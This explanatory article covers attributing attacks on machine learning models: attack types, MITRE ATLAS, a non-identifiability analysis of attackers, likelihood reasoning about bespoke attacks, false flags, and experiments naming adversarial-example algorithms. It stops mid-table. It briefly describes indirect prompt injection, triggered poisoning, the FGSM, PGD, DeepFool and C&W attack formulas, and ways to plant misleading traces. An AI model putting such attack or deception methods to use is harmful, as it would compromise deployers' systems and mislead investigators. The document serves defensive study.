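# Threat intelligence for machine learning systems: what an attack reveals about the attacker

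## What it means to attribute an attack on a machine learning model

Threat intelligence is information about attackers that an organisation collects and analyses to decide how to defend itself and respond. Governments and security companies have long gathered it on people who break into computer networks. Machine learning models are a newer target, and an attack on one leaves somewhat different traces: the altered input, the queries that came before it, the accounts that sent them and the servers behind those accounts. Attribution is the part of threat intelligence that uses such traces to work out who or what produced the attack.

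Suppose a bank uses a face-matching model to check that the person opening an account online is the person in the passport photograph. An analyst finds forty uploaded photographs in which someone has shifted the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the model accepted the wrong face each time. Each photograph is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, and the difference between it and the original is called the perturbation. A hobbyist with a downloaded attack library or an intelligence service that needs accounts in false names could have made all forty in a weekend, and the files might look exactly the same in either case. The bank must decide whether to close the accounts and patch the model, or to assume that a patient and well-funded opponent is at work elsewhere in its systems too.

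### The main kinds of attack

The attack on the bank was evasion under the taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that it still resembles the original but gets a different answer from a trained model. The main evidence is the altered input.

An attacker with no copy of the model may have to find the right alteration by repeatedly sending a photograph, noting the label or confidence score that comes back, and adjusting the photograph. This can leave thousands of near-identical queries in the logs. But the attacker can also search offline, using a surrogate model (a stand-in for the real target), and send the bank only the finished picture, which leaves almost nothing in the logs.

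Model extraction means collecting a model's answers to learn about its inner workings or to train a copy. Any single query may look innocent, so the evidence is in the volume of queries and the patterns across accounts.

Language models are also vulnerable to manipulative prompts. A user may type instructions meant to get around the model's restrictions, or an attacker may hide instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read on someone else's behalf. NIST calls the first direct prompting and the second indirect prompt injection. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page does not need an account with the model's operator.

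In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or changes training examples, sometimes so that the finished model misbehaves only when a particular pattern appears in the input. By the time anyone notices, the tampering may be months old and the evidence may be on a third party's server.

### Four levels of attribution

"Who did it?" bundles several questions together, and evidence that answers one of them may be no help with the others.

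| Level | What the investigator wants to know | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Which toolchain made the attack: the algorithm, settings, software and surrogate model | The altered input, ideally with the original; query logs |
| Operator | Which person, team or automated system carried it out | Accounts, payments, reused handles, working hours, mistakes |
| Organisation | Which group, company or agency the operator works for | Servers and tools that recur across attacks; links from a named person to an employer |
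| Sponsor | Who ordered or paid for it | Intercepted communications, human sources, money trails, political context |

Investigators of network intrusions already use a coarser version of this ladder. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) proposed the Q Model, which has three layers. The tactical layer concerns how the attack worked, the operational layer concerns its overall design and the attacker's profile, and the strategic layer concerns who is responsible and why. Method belongs to the tactical layer and sponsor to the strategic one. Operator and organisation fall in between, and it helps to keep them separate because investigators often identify the organisation through a person.

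Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, although people often treat it as a problem that one either solves or fails to solve. In their view, uncertainty tends to grow as the questions move from the technical to the political. Forensic evidence can settle how an intruder got in, but any explanation of why the intruder came is a hypothesis that needs testing against other sources, since "exploit code rarely reveals motivation".

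One of Rid and Buchanan's examples shows how an investigator can get from an intruder's handle to a person and then to an organisation. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, was tracking an intruder who used the handle "cpyy". Registration data tied the handle to a person named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder called "office", and details in the pictures, including military hats and identifiable buildings, led Hartley to the Shanghai headquarters of Unit 61486 of the People's Liberation Army. He made these links mainly through the registration record and the photo album, and the intruder's technical method contributed little. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing, but they note that security firms disagree about the value of tracing personas this way, and that FireEye and Kaspersky are more sceptical.

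How far an investigator can trace an attack depends on the range of sources available, which intelligence officers call aperture. After the discovery in 1998 of MOONLIGHT MAZE, a long series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other American bodies, investigators began with digital forensics. They then added intercepted signals, human sources and past overhead imagery of certain buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. They needed these additional sources to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. A bank has its own logs and whatever its suppliers and the authorities choose to share. It can hope to establish the method and sometimes the operator, but it will usually depend on someone with a wider aperture to identify the organisation and the sponsor.

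### Indicators, habits and the catalogues that name them

An investigation usually starts from an indicator of compromise, a concrete trace of known malicious activity. Rid and Buchanan describe a common division of these indicators into three types. Atomic indicators are single facts, such as an IP address or an email address. Computed indicators are calculated from data, and the usual example is a hash, a signature that stays the same as long as the file does. Behavioural indicators are combinations of actions, such as a certain style of email to junior staff followed by unauthorised remote connections. In the bank's case, the three types might be the address that uploaded a photograph, the hash of the image file, and a run of uploads that each differ slightly from the last. Behavioural indicators tend to last longer than the other two, because an attacker can rent a new address in minutes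 and change an image's hash by altering one pixel, but changing a way of working takes more effort.

Analysts call an attacker's habitual ways of working tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives them standard names. A tactic is a goal, such as initial access to a network. A technique is a means to that goal, such as phishing, and sub-techniques are specific forms of it, such as phishing with malicious attachments or links. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, by Zeltser, illustrates how stable habits help analysts identify an attacker with the example of the Lazarus Group, which analysts link to North Korea. The group approached employees of cryptocurrency companies with offers of well-paid jobs that delivered malicious software. Analysts could attribute new campaigns to the group because it used the same lure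 for years and across several platforms.

ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. It keeps the structure of ATT&CK and adds tactics particular to models, such as AI model access and AI attack staging, which covers preparations like building a surrogate model. The May 2026 version has 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). Much of the recent growth concerns language models and agents, and MITRE (2026) credits a single project, Secure AI, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. A technique can be listed without evidence that criminals or spies use it. ATLAS now grades the evidence behind each entry on a scale that starts at "feasible", for techniques that researchers have shown to work in an academic setting (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025).

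A shared vocabulary helps two organisations notice that they have seen the same behaviour. That behaviour is evidence about identity only if someone has also recorded which attackers behave that way, and little of this has been recorded for AI. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available sources and rated ATLAS as more suitable for operational use than the general security guidelines. They also examined the AI Incident Database, a community archive that held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, many of them accidents with no attacker. Contributors reliably fill in the deployer, the harmed party and the system involved, but fields such as the attacker's intent are optional and most reports leave them blank. A bank that identified the method behind its forty photographs would therefore have little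 to compare it with.

### Sophistication, resources, intent and threat level

An attacker's sophistication, resources, intent and threat level are four different things. Sophistication is the technical difficulty of what the attacker did. Resources are the money, people, time and computing power behind it. Intent is what the attacker wants. Threat level is how much harm the attacker is likely to do, given capability, intent and access. When an attack doesn't match a known attacker, inferring an amateur from crude work, or a professional and perhaps a state from elegant work, confuses these four things.

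An attack's sophistication, the attacker's resources and the attacker's intent can easily differ. A doctoral student who devises a new attack on the bank's model, tries it and then reports it to the bank has carried out a sophisticated attack with few resources and no wish to harm anyone. An intelligence service with large resources and a hostile purpose might simply run a downloaded tool against the same model and get its forty accounts. The service is by far the greater threat, even though its attack is less sophisticated.

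Published cases show a similar mismatch. The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* compares two episodes from 2015. In the first, Kaspersky exposed a group it named Equation, quite probably a division of the US National Security Agency, whose code could hide in a hard drive's firmware and survive a complete wipe. In the second, the British telecoms company TalkTalk suffered several breaches and described one of them as "sophisticated and coordinated". At least one of the TalkTalk breaches relied on SQL injection, an old and easily blocked method of inserting commands into a database query, and police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. The company still received the largest fine its regulator had ever issued. Victims have reasons to exaggerate their attackers' skill, since customers may forgive a breach that seemed unstoppable and an insurer is more likely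 to pay for one.

Capable attackers have reasons to look ordinary. Public tools save money and training, and they give investigators less evidence. The Belfer Center paper uses the term "conservation of sophistication" for the policy of using the least sophisticated capability that will do the job. Equation seems to have followed this policy, since researchers believe the group deployed its hard-drive module only five times.

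Guerrero-Saade (2018), in *Draw me like one of your French APTs*, argues that analysts should stop using sophistication as their main measure of attackers. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a group that runs sustained campaigns.) One reason is that people now use the word for publicity and as an excuse. More seriously, sophistication is a poor measure. Unskilled attackers borrow code because they cannot write their own, well-resourced teams mostly build in-house, and cunning attackers return to borrowed code to hide among its many other users. An off-the-shelf attack, made with a public or purchased tool largely unchanged, could therefore come from an unskilled attacker or a cunning one. State backing does not guarantee good tools either. Guerrero-Saade describes government teams that get by on commercial malware, some of it pirated, along with old exploits and phishing. He proposes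 instead a profile based on many observable traits, including working hours, the upkeep of servers, the choice of victims and the care a group takes with its expensive tools. Analysts would treat the profile as a set of hypotheses and revise it as the group changes.

Attackers can also plant false traces of their methods. The malware that struck the 2018 Winter Olympics in PyeongChang contained a fragment of metadata copied from a group that analysts tie to North Korea. The fragment was a false flag, meant to make the attack look like someone else's work, and early analysis did point to North Korea. US prosecutors later charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, as Zeltser recounts.

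Sometimes, though, an attack's technical demands do narrow the list of suspects. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Rid and Buchanan explain that its makers needed detailed parameters of the plant's machinery, used four or five previously unknown software flaws, and must have tested the program on centrifuges of the same rare type. No non-state group, and few governments, could have done all that. Much of the narrowing came from the need for information and equipment that hardly anyone could obtain, and skill alone would have excluded fewer suspects. An attack on a model might narrow the list in a similar way if it depended on, say, unpublished details of the model's design.

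### The hypothesis, and who has most at stake in it

Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) brought this line of thought to machine learning in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*. Working at MITRE, they asked whether an altered input retains a signal of the algorithm, model architecture and settings that produced it. They suggested that recovering these could help "determine the sophistication of the attacker, the resources they have available". They had in mind public toolkits, which anyone can download, so an attack that fits none of them stands out and may help an analyst learn about its maker. A defender could extend this idea into the rule that a bespoke attack, one that its maker built or substantially adapted for a single target, signals a more dangerous adversary than an off-the-shelf one.

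The rule helps the bank only if four conditions hold. Someone must first notice that the photographs are adversarial, which Dotter and colleagues assume has already happened. The perturbation must carry enough traces of its toolchain to identify it, and their own experiments identified algorithms better than settings. The analyst must be able to tell a bespoke tool from a public one that nobody at the bank has seen before. Finally, bespoke tools must be more common among dangerous attackers than among harmless ones, and the experience of network security gives most reason to doubt this condition. Guitton and Korzak (2013) warned in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* that sophistication may not be enough to determine where an attack came from, and Dotter and colleagues cite the warning. Accessible AI tools weaken the inference further because, as Krawczyk and colleagues observe,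 they may let people without technical training carry out complex attacks.

High-threat deployers, meaning organisations whose models are plausible targets for well-resourced adversaries, have the most at stake. Whether an organisation belongs in this group depends more on what an attacker could gain through its model than on its size. As rules of thumb, Rid and Buchanan link the targeting of card data to organised criminals, product designs to competitors in countries that practise economic espionage, and political or military plans to intelligence agencies. Zeltser cites a US government advisory on the group Salt Typhoon, which targeted telecoms, government, transport, lodging and military networks, a range that suggests a government's interest. The high-threat group would therefore include a ministry, telecoms operator or defence contractor that uses a model for sensitive work, and an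 AI developer whose model is itself worth copying. It also includes the bank if accounts in false names would help a state move money or evade sanctions, but probably not a shop that uses a model to recommend shoes. If the same downloaded tool turns up in the logs of both the shop and the ministry, the ministry has much less reason to assume that an amateur was using it.

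## What an attack can reveal in principle

Suppose the bank knew which photographs the attacker had altered, held the original of each one, and could measure every changed pixel exactly. Whether it could then work back to the attacker is partly a mathematical question, which *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) answers for some simple models. The paper finds that very different attackers can fit the same attack equally well, but that a defender may not need to tell them apart to build a good defence.

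### An attacker as knowledge, capability and objective

Choi and colleagues describe an attacker by three components. Knowledge (K) is what the attacker believes about the target, which in practice is usually a surrogate model. Capability (C) is the range of changes the attacker can make to an input. Objective (O) is what the attacker wants the model to output. Even if the bank recovered all three perfectly, it would learn mostly about the method and only a little about the operator, because none of them includes a name or an employer.

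The attacker produces an attack by solving an optimisation problem. For an input x, the best perturbation is

a* = arg max g_O(f_K, x, a), over all a in A_C

Here f_K is the model the attacker has in mind, A_C is the set of changes the attacker can make, and g_O measures how well a change serves the attacker's purpose. The attacker picks the feasible change that should work best.

Attribution is the inverse problem, in which the defender sees x and a and infers which K, C and O could have produced them. The attacker is non-identifiable if several combinations of K, C and O lead to the same a.

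### Why different attackers can produce the same attack

Choi and colleagues prove that this happens with linear models, which multiply each input feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. Take any attack a that the attacker is able to make. Then:

- for every K and C, there is an O that makes a the best attack
- for every K and O, there is a C that makes a the best attack
- for every C and O, there is a K that makes a the best attack

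An analyst can therefore propose any values at all for two of the components, and some value of the third will complete the story.

A small example shows how. Say the bank scores account applications with a linear model that has two inputs, declared income and years at the current address, both on a common scale. An attacker falsifies the two by amounts a = (a₁, a₂). The attacker wants to maximise k·a, where k holds the weights that the attacker believes the bank uses, subject to aᵀCa ≤ 1, where the matrix C sets the cost of falsifying each input. The solution is

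a = C⁻¹k / √(kᵀC⁻¹k)

Attacker A believes income counts twice as much as address history, so k = (2, 1). The attacker finds both equally easy to falsify, so C is the identity matrix. The best attack is (2, 1)/√5, or about (0.89, 0.45).

Attacker B believes the inputs count equally, so k = (1, 1), but finds address history twice as hard to falsify, so C = diag(5/6, 5/3). Then C⁻¹k = (6/5, 3/5), and dividing this by √(9/5) gives (2, 1)/√5 again.

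The two applications are identical. If the bank's real weights are 2 and 1, and the bank keeps them secret, then A may have an informant or a stolen copy of the model, while B has guessed wrong and has trouble forging utility bills. The bank would want to know which of them it is facing, but it would need information from outside the attack. For example, if it learned from an arrested forger that both documents cost the same to fake, it could conclude that k is proportional to (2, 1).

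The general proof uses the same idea. With several outputs, the attacker believes the weight matrix is M, values the outputs according to a matrix W, and maximises (Ma)ᵀW(Ma) within the limit set by C. If we rescale the inputs so that the feasible changes form a sphere, M, W and C combine into a single matrix that stretches the sphere, and the best attack points in the direction stretched most. The analyst sees only this direction, which many different combinations of M, W and C could produce.

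The proof of the first statement, about objectives, assumes that M is invertible, which requires as many outputs as inputs. With a single output, W is just a positive number and cannot change the attack's direction. In the proof of the second statement, C is chosen so that the attacker's limit equals the quantity the attacker is maximising. Every attack at the limit then scores the same, so the observed attack is only tied for best. If a has some effect on the attacker's model, adding a penalty to C for every direction except that of a breaks the tie, and the statement still holds.

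Collecting more attacks doesn't help when the model is linear. Adding a perturbation a to any input changes the output by Ma, so the best perturbation is the same every time, and the bank would learn no more from a thousand falsified applications than from one.

### What the experiments recovered

Choi and colleagues built a method, also named SHERLOC, that searches for the K, C and O whose predicted attacks are closest to the observed ones. For each guess about the attacker, the method must solve the attacker's optimisation problem again for every input. They tested it on linear and logistic regression and on polynomial classifiers, using synthetic data and three public datasets: energy data, breast cancer diagnoses and handwritten digits.

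The reconstruction score measures whether the inferred attacker behaves like the real one, and the recovery score measures whether the inferred K, C or O is close to the truth. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the starting guess. A negative recovery score means the estimate ended up further from the truth than the guess.

Reconstruction was nearly perfect, at 0.95 or above throughout the synthetic tests. Recovery was another matter:

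| Component | Linear, 2 features | Linear, 16 features | Polynomial, 16 features | Polynomial, handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.64–0.72 | 0.31–0.38 |
| Capability | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.19–0.49 |
| Objective | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.87–0.95 |

The first three columns come from synthetic data and somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they show the best configuration that also passed the reconstruction test. For the linear capability scores, Choi and colleagues also made the task easier by giving the method the shape and scale of the attacker's true limits, so it only had to find their orientation. On the breast cancer data, a linear model reconstructed the attacks perfectly but had a capability score of −11.7, meaning that the attacker it inferred was quite unlike the real one.

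Choi and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity grows with the number of features. Capability recovery fits this well, falling steadily from 1.00 at two features to 0.17 at eight and 0.07 at sixteen. Objective recovery dropped sharply after two features and then rose slightly, and knowledge recovery showed no clear trend. Still, even a small photograph has thousands of pixels, and these results give no reason to expect the problem to get easier at that scale.

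Polynomial models do better because they are curved. The effect of a change depends on the starting input, so the attacker's best move differs between inputs, and each observed attack adds a new constraint. These constraints were enough to recover the attacker's capability and objective almost perfectly on synthetic data, but capability recovery was much weaker on the handwritten digits.

The attacker's knowledge remained the hardest component to recover from polynomial models. Increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 raised its score only from about 0.47 to 0.50. This is a problem for threat intelligence, because knowledge is the component that would reveal a leak or a stolen copy of the model.

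The defensive results are more encouraging. Choi and colleagues retrained each model with a penalty that made it less sensitive to one particular attacker. They did this with a default attacker, with the attacker that SHERLOC had inferred and with the true one, and then calculated

gain = (inferred − default) / (true − default)

where each term is the strength of the resulting defence. A gain of 1 means that the inferred attacker was as useful as the truth. When the method had inferred the attacker's knowledge, the gain was 0.89 to 1.00, which is the basis for their claim of roughly 90–100% of the possible improvement. When it had inferred the objective, the gain ranged from 0.72 to 1.05. On linear models of the handwritten digits, the method recovered almost nothing of the attacker's knowledge and still achieved 95–97% of the possible benefit.

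These are shares of a small gain. On the two classification datasets, even perfect information about the attacker raised the probability the model gave to the right answer by only 2 to 6.5 percentage points. Choi and colleagues left out settings where such information made no measurable difference, and they could not judge defences based on capability because there was too little room for improvement.

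The example of A and B shows why a wrong inference about the attacker can still lead to a good defence. A model hardened against (2, 1)/√5 resists both of them. But suppose the bank reverses its weights to (1, 2) and both attackers find out. A, who can falsify either input with equal ease, switches to (1, 2)/√5. B, who still finds address history harder to falsify, changes both inputs equally, by about 0.63 each, and has about 15% less effect on the score than A. A defence built on past behaviour covers what the attacker has been doing, but predicting how the attacker will respond to a change requires knowing more about them. A defender can therefore learn about an attacker by changing the model and watching how the attacks adapt.

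All of this depends on conditions that a real investigation may not meet. The defender must have the original input, which a bank that receives only the finished photograph does not. The defender must also know the general form of the attacker's problem and lack only the particular values, and the attacks must be close to the best available to the attacker. In the version Choi and colleagues spell out for recovering the attacker's knowledge, the defender already knows the attacker's true capability and objective. The models are also far simpler than a face-matching network. The proof of non-identifiability shows that even a perfect record of an attack may not identify the attacker, but it covers only linear models and doesn't establish the same for deep networks.

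### A bespoke attack as evidence

Analysts can express the same idea as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A and B would both have produced the observed application, so the ratio is 1 and the bank should not change its beliefs. Its conclusion then depends on its prior beliefs, including any prejudice in them. Rid and Buchanan illustrate this danger with an invented case in which Saudi investigators discover that a few Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators conclude that Iran must have ordered it, although the evidence does not fully support the link.

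Whether an attack is bespoke or off-the-shelf can be more informative, because different kinds of attacker may tend to use different kinds of tool. How much more informative depends on how often each kind of attacker uses each kind of tool. Nobody has measured those rates, so the figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that 5% of attacks on models like the bank's come from well-resourced attackers. Suppose also that 40% of those attacks are bespoke, against 2% of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio for a bespoke attack is 40/2 = 20. The prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 19, which is a probability of 51%. Now suppose instead that 20% of other attackers' work is bespoke, perhaps because AI tools have made it easier to build. The ratio drops to 2, and the probability reaches only 9.5%. In a thousand attacks, the counts would be as follows:

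| What the analyst sees | From well-resourced attackers | From others | Chance that the attacker is well resourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke, if 2% of others' attacks are bespoke | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| Off-the-shelf, same case | 30 | 931 | 3.1% |
| Bespoke, if 20% of others' attacks are bespoke | 20 | 190 | 9.5% |
| Off-the-shelf, same case | 30 | 760 | 3.8% |

The rate among well-resourced attackers is the same in both cases. The conclusion changes because other attackers behave differently, and a defender who studies only famous state operations will not learn how those other attackers behave.

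In the first case, a bespoke attack raises the probability from 5% to 51%, while an off-the-shelf one lowers it only to about 3%. This asymmetry follows from the likelihood ratios. If a share p of well-resourced attackers' work is bespoke, and a share q of other attackers' work is, the likelihood ratio for a bespoke attack is p/q, which grows without limit as q shrinks. The ratio for an off-the-shelf attack is (1 − p)/(1 − q), which can never fall below 1 − p. With p at 40%, an off-the-shelf attack can't cut the odds by more than two-fifths, however rare bespoke work is among other attackers. For it to cut the odds to a tenth of their prior value, at least 90% of well-resourced attackers' work would have to be bespoke.

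A bespoke attack shows that the attacker had access to some capability, but an attacker who uses a simple one may have had the same capability and not used it. The Belfer Center paper warns analysts never to conclude that an actor lacks sophistication because its operators used public tools. It gives the example of Phineas Fisher, a noteworthy hacker who said he relied largely on such tools. Even the best-funded agencies have to choose where to put their effort. The makers of Stuxnet, for example, reportedly built an extensive test site but took less care over secrecy.

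An attacker may also have access to a capability without owning it. Rid and Buchanan describe a report by the security firm FireEye on "digital quartermasters", suppliers that provide the same software to several malicious groups. A tool that looks custom-built may therefore come from a supplier with many customers.

The defender's initial estimate of the threat matters as much as the tool the attacker uses. On the first set of figures, a shop that begins with a 0.1% chance of facing a well-resourced attacker would reach only 2% after a bespoke attack. A ministry that begins at 30% would still be at 21% after seeing only a downloaded tool. How each should respond depends on the harm that would result from overestimating or underestimating the attacker.

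The calculation is easy to misuse in two ways. One is to count the same evidence repeatedly. The bank has forty photographs, but if one person made them all with one program, it has only one observation of a toolchain, and multiplying by the ratio forty times would produce unwarranted near-certainty. The other is to assume that the analyst can always recognise a bespoke attack. Suppose the analyst mistakes 5% of off-the-shelf attacks for bespoke ones. Off-the-shelf attacks are so common that these errors outnumber the real bespoke attacks, and the 51% falls to about 25%.

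Rid and Buchanan are wary of putting numbers on attribution. They argue that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight", and criticize one published model of the timing of cyber conflict for false precision. Their warning applies to reporting 51% as a finding. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that the quantity that matters most here is how often ordinary attackers do bespoke work, and how little an analyst knows about it.

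A better assessment would also look beyond the tool. The Belfer Center paper adapts a framework by David Aitel, a former operator at the National Security Agency, that has six components: the sourcing of tools, their usage, network communications, testing, persistence and operational security. The paper adds speed, mistakes and the scope of the mission. The distinction between bespoke and off-the-shelf tools covers little more than the first component. In the 2014 attack on the Sands Casino, for example, the intruders wiped many computers, but their poor understanding of the network limited the damage. Conversely, an attacker who runs a downloaded tool quickly, without errors and with separate infrastructure for every target shows skill that an analyst would miss by looking only at the tool.

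### Sophistication as a criterion for attribution

Guitton and Korzak warned that sophistication may not be enough to establish an attack's origin. Guitton's slides for the Swiss Cyber Storm conference (2017) go further, listing sophistication among the "misleading criteria" for state sponsorship, along with the scale of the attack, its beneficiaries and the geopolitical context. Analysts do infer state sponsorship from sophistication. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how the sophistication of the intrusion into the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, suggested a foreign intelligence service rather than ordinary hacktivists. Such a conclusion may be correct even if sophistication is weak evidence for it.

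According to the Belfer Center paper, people too often call an operation sophisticated simply because it succeeded. Guerrero-Saade observes that analysts use the term to rank attackers by technical capability and resources together. An analyst who calls an attack sophisticated in this sense and then infers that the attacker was well resourced has assumed the conclusion.

The other weakness is that sophistication is evidence of a government attacker only if it is rare outside governments. Even then, it is a poor guide to danger, because actors at every level of sophistication can carry out damaging campaigns, as *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) notes.

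The best reply is Rid and Buchanan's account of Stuxnet, an attack that required information and test equipment only a few governments could have obtained. A lone criminal would have had almost no chance of producing Stuxnet, so the likelihood ratio outweighs even a strong prior belief that one did. The theorem of Choi and colleagues is compatible with this argument because it covers only attackers who are capable of the attack. Evidence of capability can therefore exclude suspects even when it can't distinguish between those who remain.

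The reply and the objection are compatible, because Guitton and Korzak deny that sophistication is enough to identify an attacker, while Rid and Buchanan show that extreme requirements can shorten the list of suspects. Other clues to Stuxnet's origin had little to do with difficulty. Richard Clarke, a former US counter-terrorism official, thought the program's careful checks on its target felt like the work of a team of Washington lawyers. Researchers connected Stuxnet to Duqu, a later espionage program, because the two shared important modules whose code was not widely available. This rarity mattered because, as Rid and Buchanan note, widely used code is a poor indicator of who used it.

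An attack on a model shows that the attacker had something scarce only if the attack required it. Attacker B's attack was consistent with knowing the bank's secret weights, but B matched them by luck, which is easy when there are only two. If an attack depended on thousands of confidential values at once, and no surrogate trained on public data could have served instead, luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

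### False flags

The discussion so far assumes that the attacker is only trying to fool the model. Some attackers also try to mislead the analyst, as in the cyberattack on the PyeongChang Olympics.

*Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) describes some traces analysts rely on. Program files can contain language identifiers from the developer's computer, and phishing documents often contain a lot of metadata. Disciplined attackers work on virtual machines with nondescript user names, but they occasionally leave an original user handle behind. Rid and Buchanan consider language traces and working hours relatively easy to fake.

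A trace that can be faked is weaker evidence, even in cases where nobody faked it. Suppose some metadata appears in 30% of attacks by group X and in 1% of attacks by anyone else. The likelihood ratio is 30, which is strong evidence. If one in ten of the other attackers plants the metadata on purpose, it appears in about 11% of their attacks, and the ratio falls below 3. If a share f of other attackers plant the trace, the ratio can never exceed 1/f, however rare the trace is when nobody plants it. That share will probably rise as analysts come to trust the trace, since forgers will want to plant whatever analysts find most convincing.

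Several planted traces may also look like independent confirmation. When Kaspersky exposed the espionage program Careto in 2014, it cited web addresses that imitated Spanish newspapers, Spanish language settings on the developers' machines, and slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. There is no particular reason to think these were faked. But a forger who wanted to look Spanish would have planted all three together, so an analyst who treated them as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios would overstate the strength of the evidence.

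Deception weakens an attack only slightly on a linear model too. Suppose attacker A, with k = (2, 1), wants to pass for someone who believes the inputs count equally. A can submit (1, 1)/√2 instead of the ideal (2, 1)/√5, which reduces the effect on the score by about 5%, from 2.24 to 2.12. SHERLOC assumes that the attacker is only trying to move the model's output, so it would look for an attacker of that kind and could find one that fits the misleading input perfectly.

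Faking a lack of skill is much easier than faking skill. A capable attacker can run a downloaded tool and leave the same traces as an amateur, but an amateur who wants to look like an intelligence service has to buy, steal or build something that an intelligence service would use. The possibility of false flags therefore makes an off-the-shelf attack even weaker evidence that the attacker lacks skill, while a bespoke attack that really needed scarce knowledge or equipment remains strong evidence of a capable attacker.

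## Experiments that recover the attack method from altered inputs

In July 2020 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a project on inferring an attacker's tools from the attack. DARPA's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020) covered attacks on machine learning models as well as falsified images, video, audio and text meant to deceive people. DARPA hoped that recovering the tools would help identify the attacker.

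Military & Aerospace Electronics (2020) reported that the project had two phases. Phase 1 was to produce algorithms that identify the toolchain behind an attack, and Phase 2 was to develop large databases of toolchains to support attribution and defence. In the long run, DARPA wanted methods that could learn a tool's signature from a few attacks and sort attacks into families with little prior knowledge of the tools.

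DARPA also held a view close to the rule that a bespoke attack signals a more dangerous adversary. According to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020), DARPA reasoned that a slightly modified public toolchain would show the attacker had the skill to modify one. An attack of an unknown type, unrelated to earlier tools, might come from a highly skilled attacker with significant resources. DARPA warned that real toolchains could combine several tools, including some that hide the deception.

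RED was probably a modest effort, since DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Mitigations of Emergent Execution (AIMEE)*, a sister project under the same announcement, limited each award to $1 million over both phases. In May 2022, DOT&E's *RED* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's testing office, still described the project in terms of its original aims. The project's results are easiest to see in research papers, some funded by DARPA and others that cite RED as their motivation. In all the experiments described below, the researchers made the attacks themselves, so they knew the right answers. That suits Phase 1's aims, but a database that supports attribution would also need attacks by real adversaries.

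### How algorithms leave different marks

The experiments mostly use four algorithms published between 2014 and 2018. Each one starts from the gradient, which shows, for every pixel, whether a slight increase in brightness would raise or lower the model's error, and by how much.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a single move. It keeps the direction for each pixel, ignores the rate, and changes every pixel by the same amount ε:

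x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ)

Here ℓ measures the model's error on the correct label. If the gradient at three pixels is 0.8, −0.1 and 0.02, and ε is 8 brightness levels out of 255, the pixels change by +8, −8 and +8. Almost the whole perturbation therefore consists of two values, a pattern that is easy to notice.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller version of this move, recalculating the gradient each time:

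x′ₜ₊₁ = clip(x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ))

The clipping step keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. With a step size α of 2 and a limit ε of 8, a pixel whose gradient always has the same sign reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. If the sign keeps flipping, the pixel ends up short of the limit. So PGD leaves many pixels at the limit and others at intermediate values.

DeepFool has no fixed limit. It treats the boundary between two of the model's answers as flat near the image, takes the shortest step to that boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. If the flat boundary is w·x + b = 0, the step is

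−(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖²

A pixel with a weight of 0.8 changes eight times as much as one with a weight of 0.1, whereas FGSM would change both equally. The size of the perturbation also varies between images, because some lie closer to a boundary than others.

The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · t(x + δ)

The function t falls to zero or below only when the model gives the answer the attacker has chosen, and the constant c sets the weight of t relative to the size of δ. The search may take a thousand steps and tends to leave a faint, uneven perturbation. A confidence setting, κ, can require the chosen answer to outscore every other answer by a margin.

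The algorithms also differ in how they measure the size of the change to an image. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. FGSM and PGD usually use L∞, and DeepFool and C&W usually use L2, but each has versions that use other norms.

On a linear model, some of these marks would disappear. The gradient would be the same everywhere, so PGD, given enough steps, would push every pixel to its limit and finish exactly where FGSM does. DeepFool and C&W would both move straight towards the boundary. Choi and colleagues' analysis assumes that the attacker finds the best possible perturbation, but real algorithms applied to deep networks fall short of this in different ways. These shortcomings are much of what a classifier can learn to recognise.

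### Naming the algorithm from the finished image

Dotter and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests. They trained three common image-recognition architectures (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50) on two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They attacked each model with FGSM, DeepFool and C&W, using code adapted from the public CleverHans library, and kept only the sets of images that fooled the model.

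Finally, they trained a separate classifier to name the algorithm behind each altered image. Every image was already known to be adversarial and came from one of the three algorithms, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Versions of the attacks | Model attacked | Overall accuracy | C&W images | DeepFool images | FGSM images |
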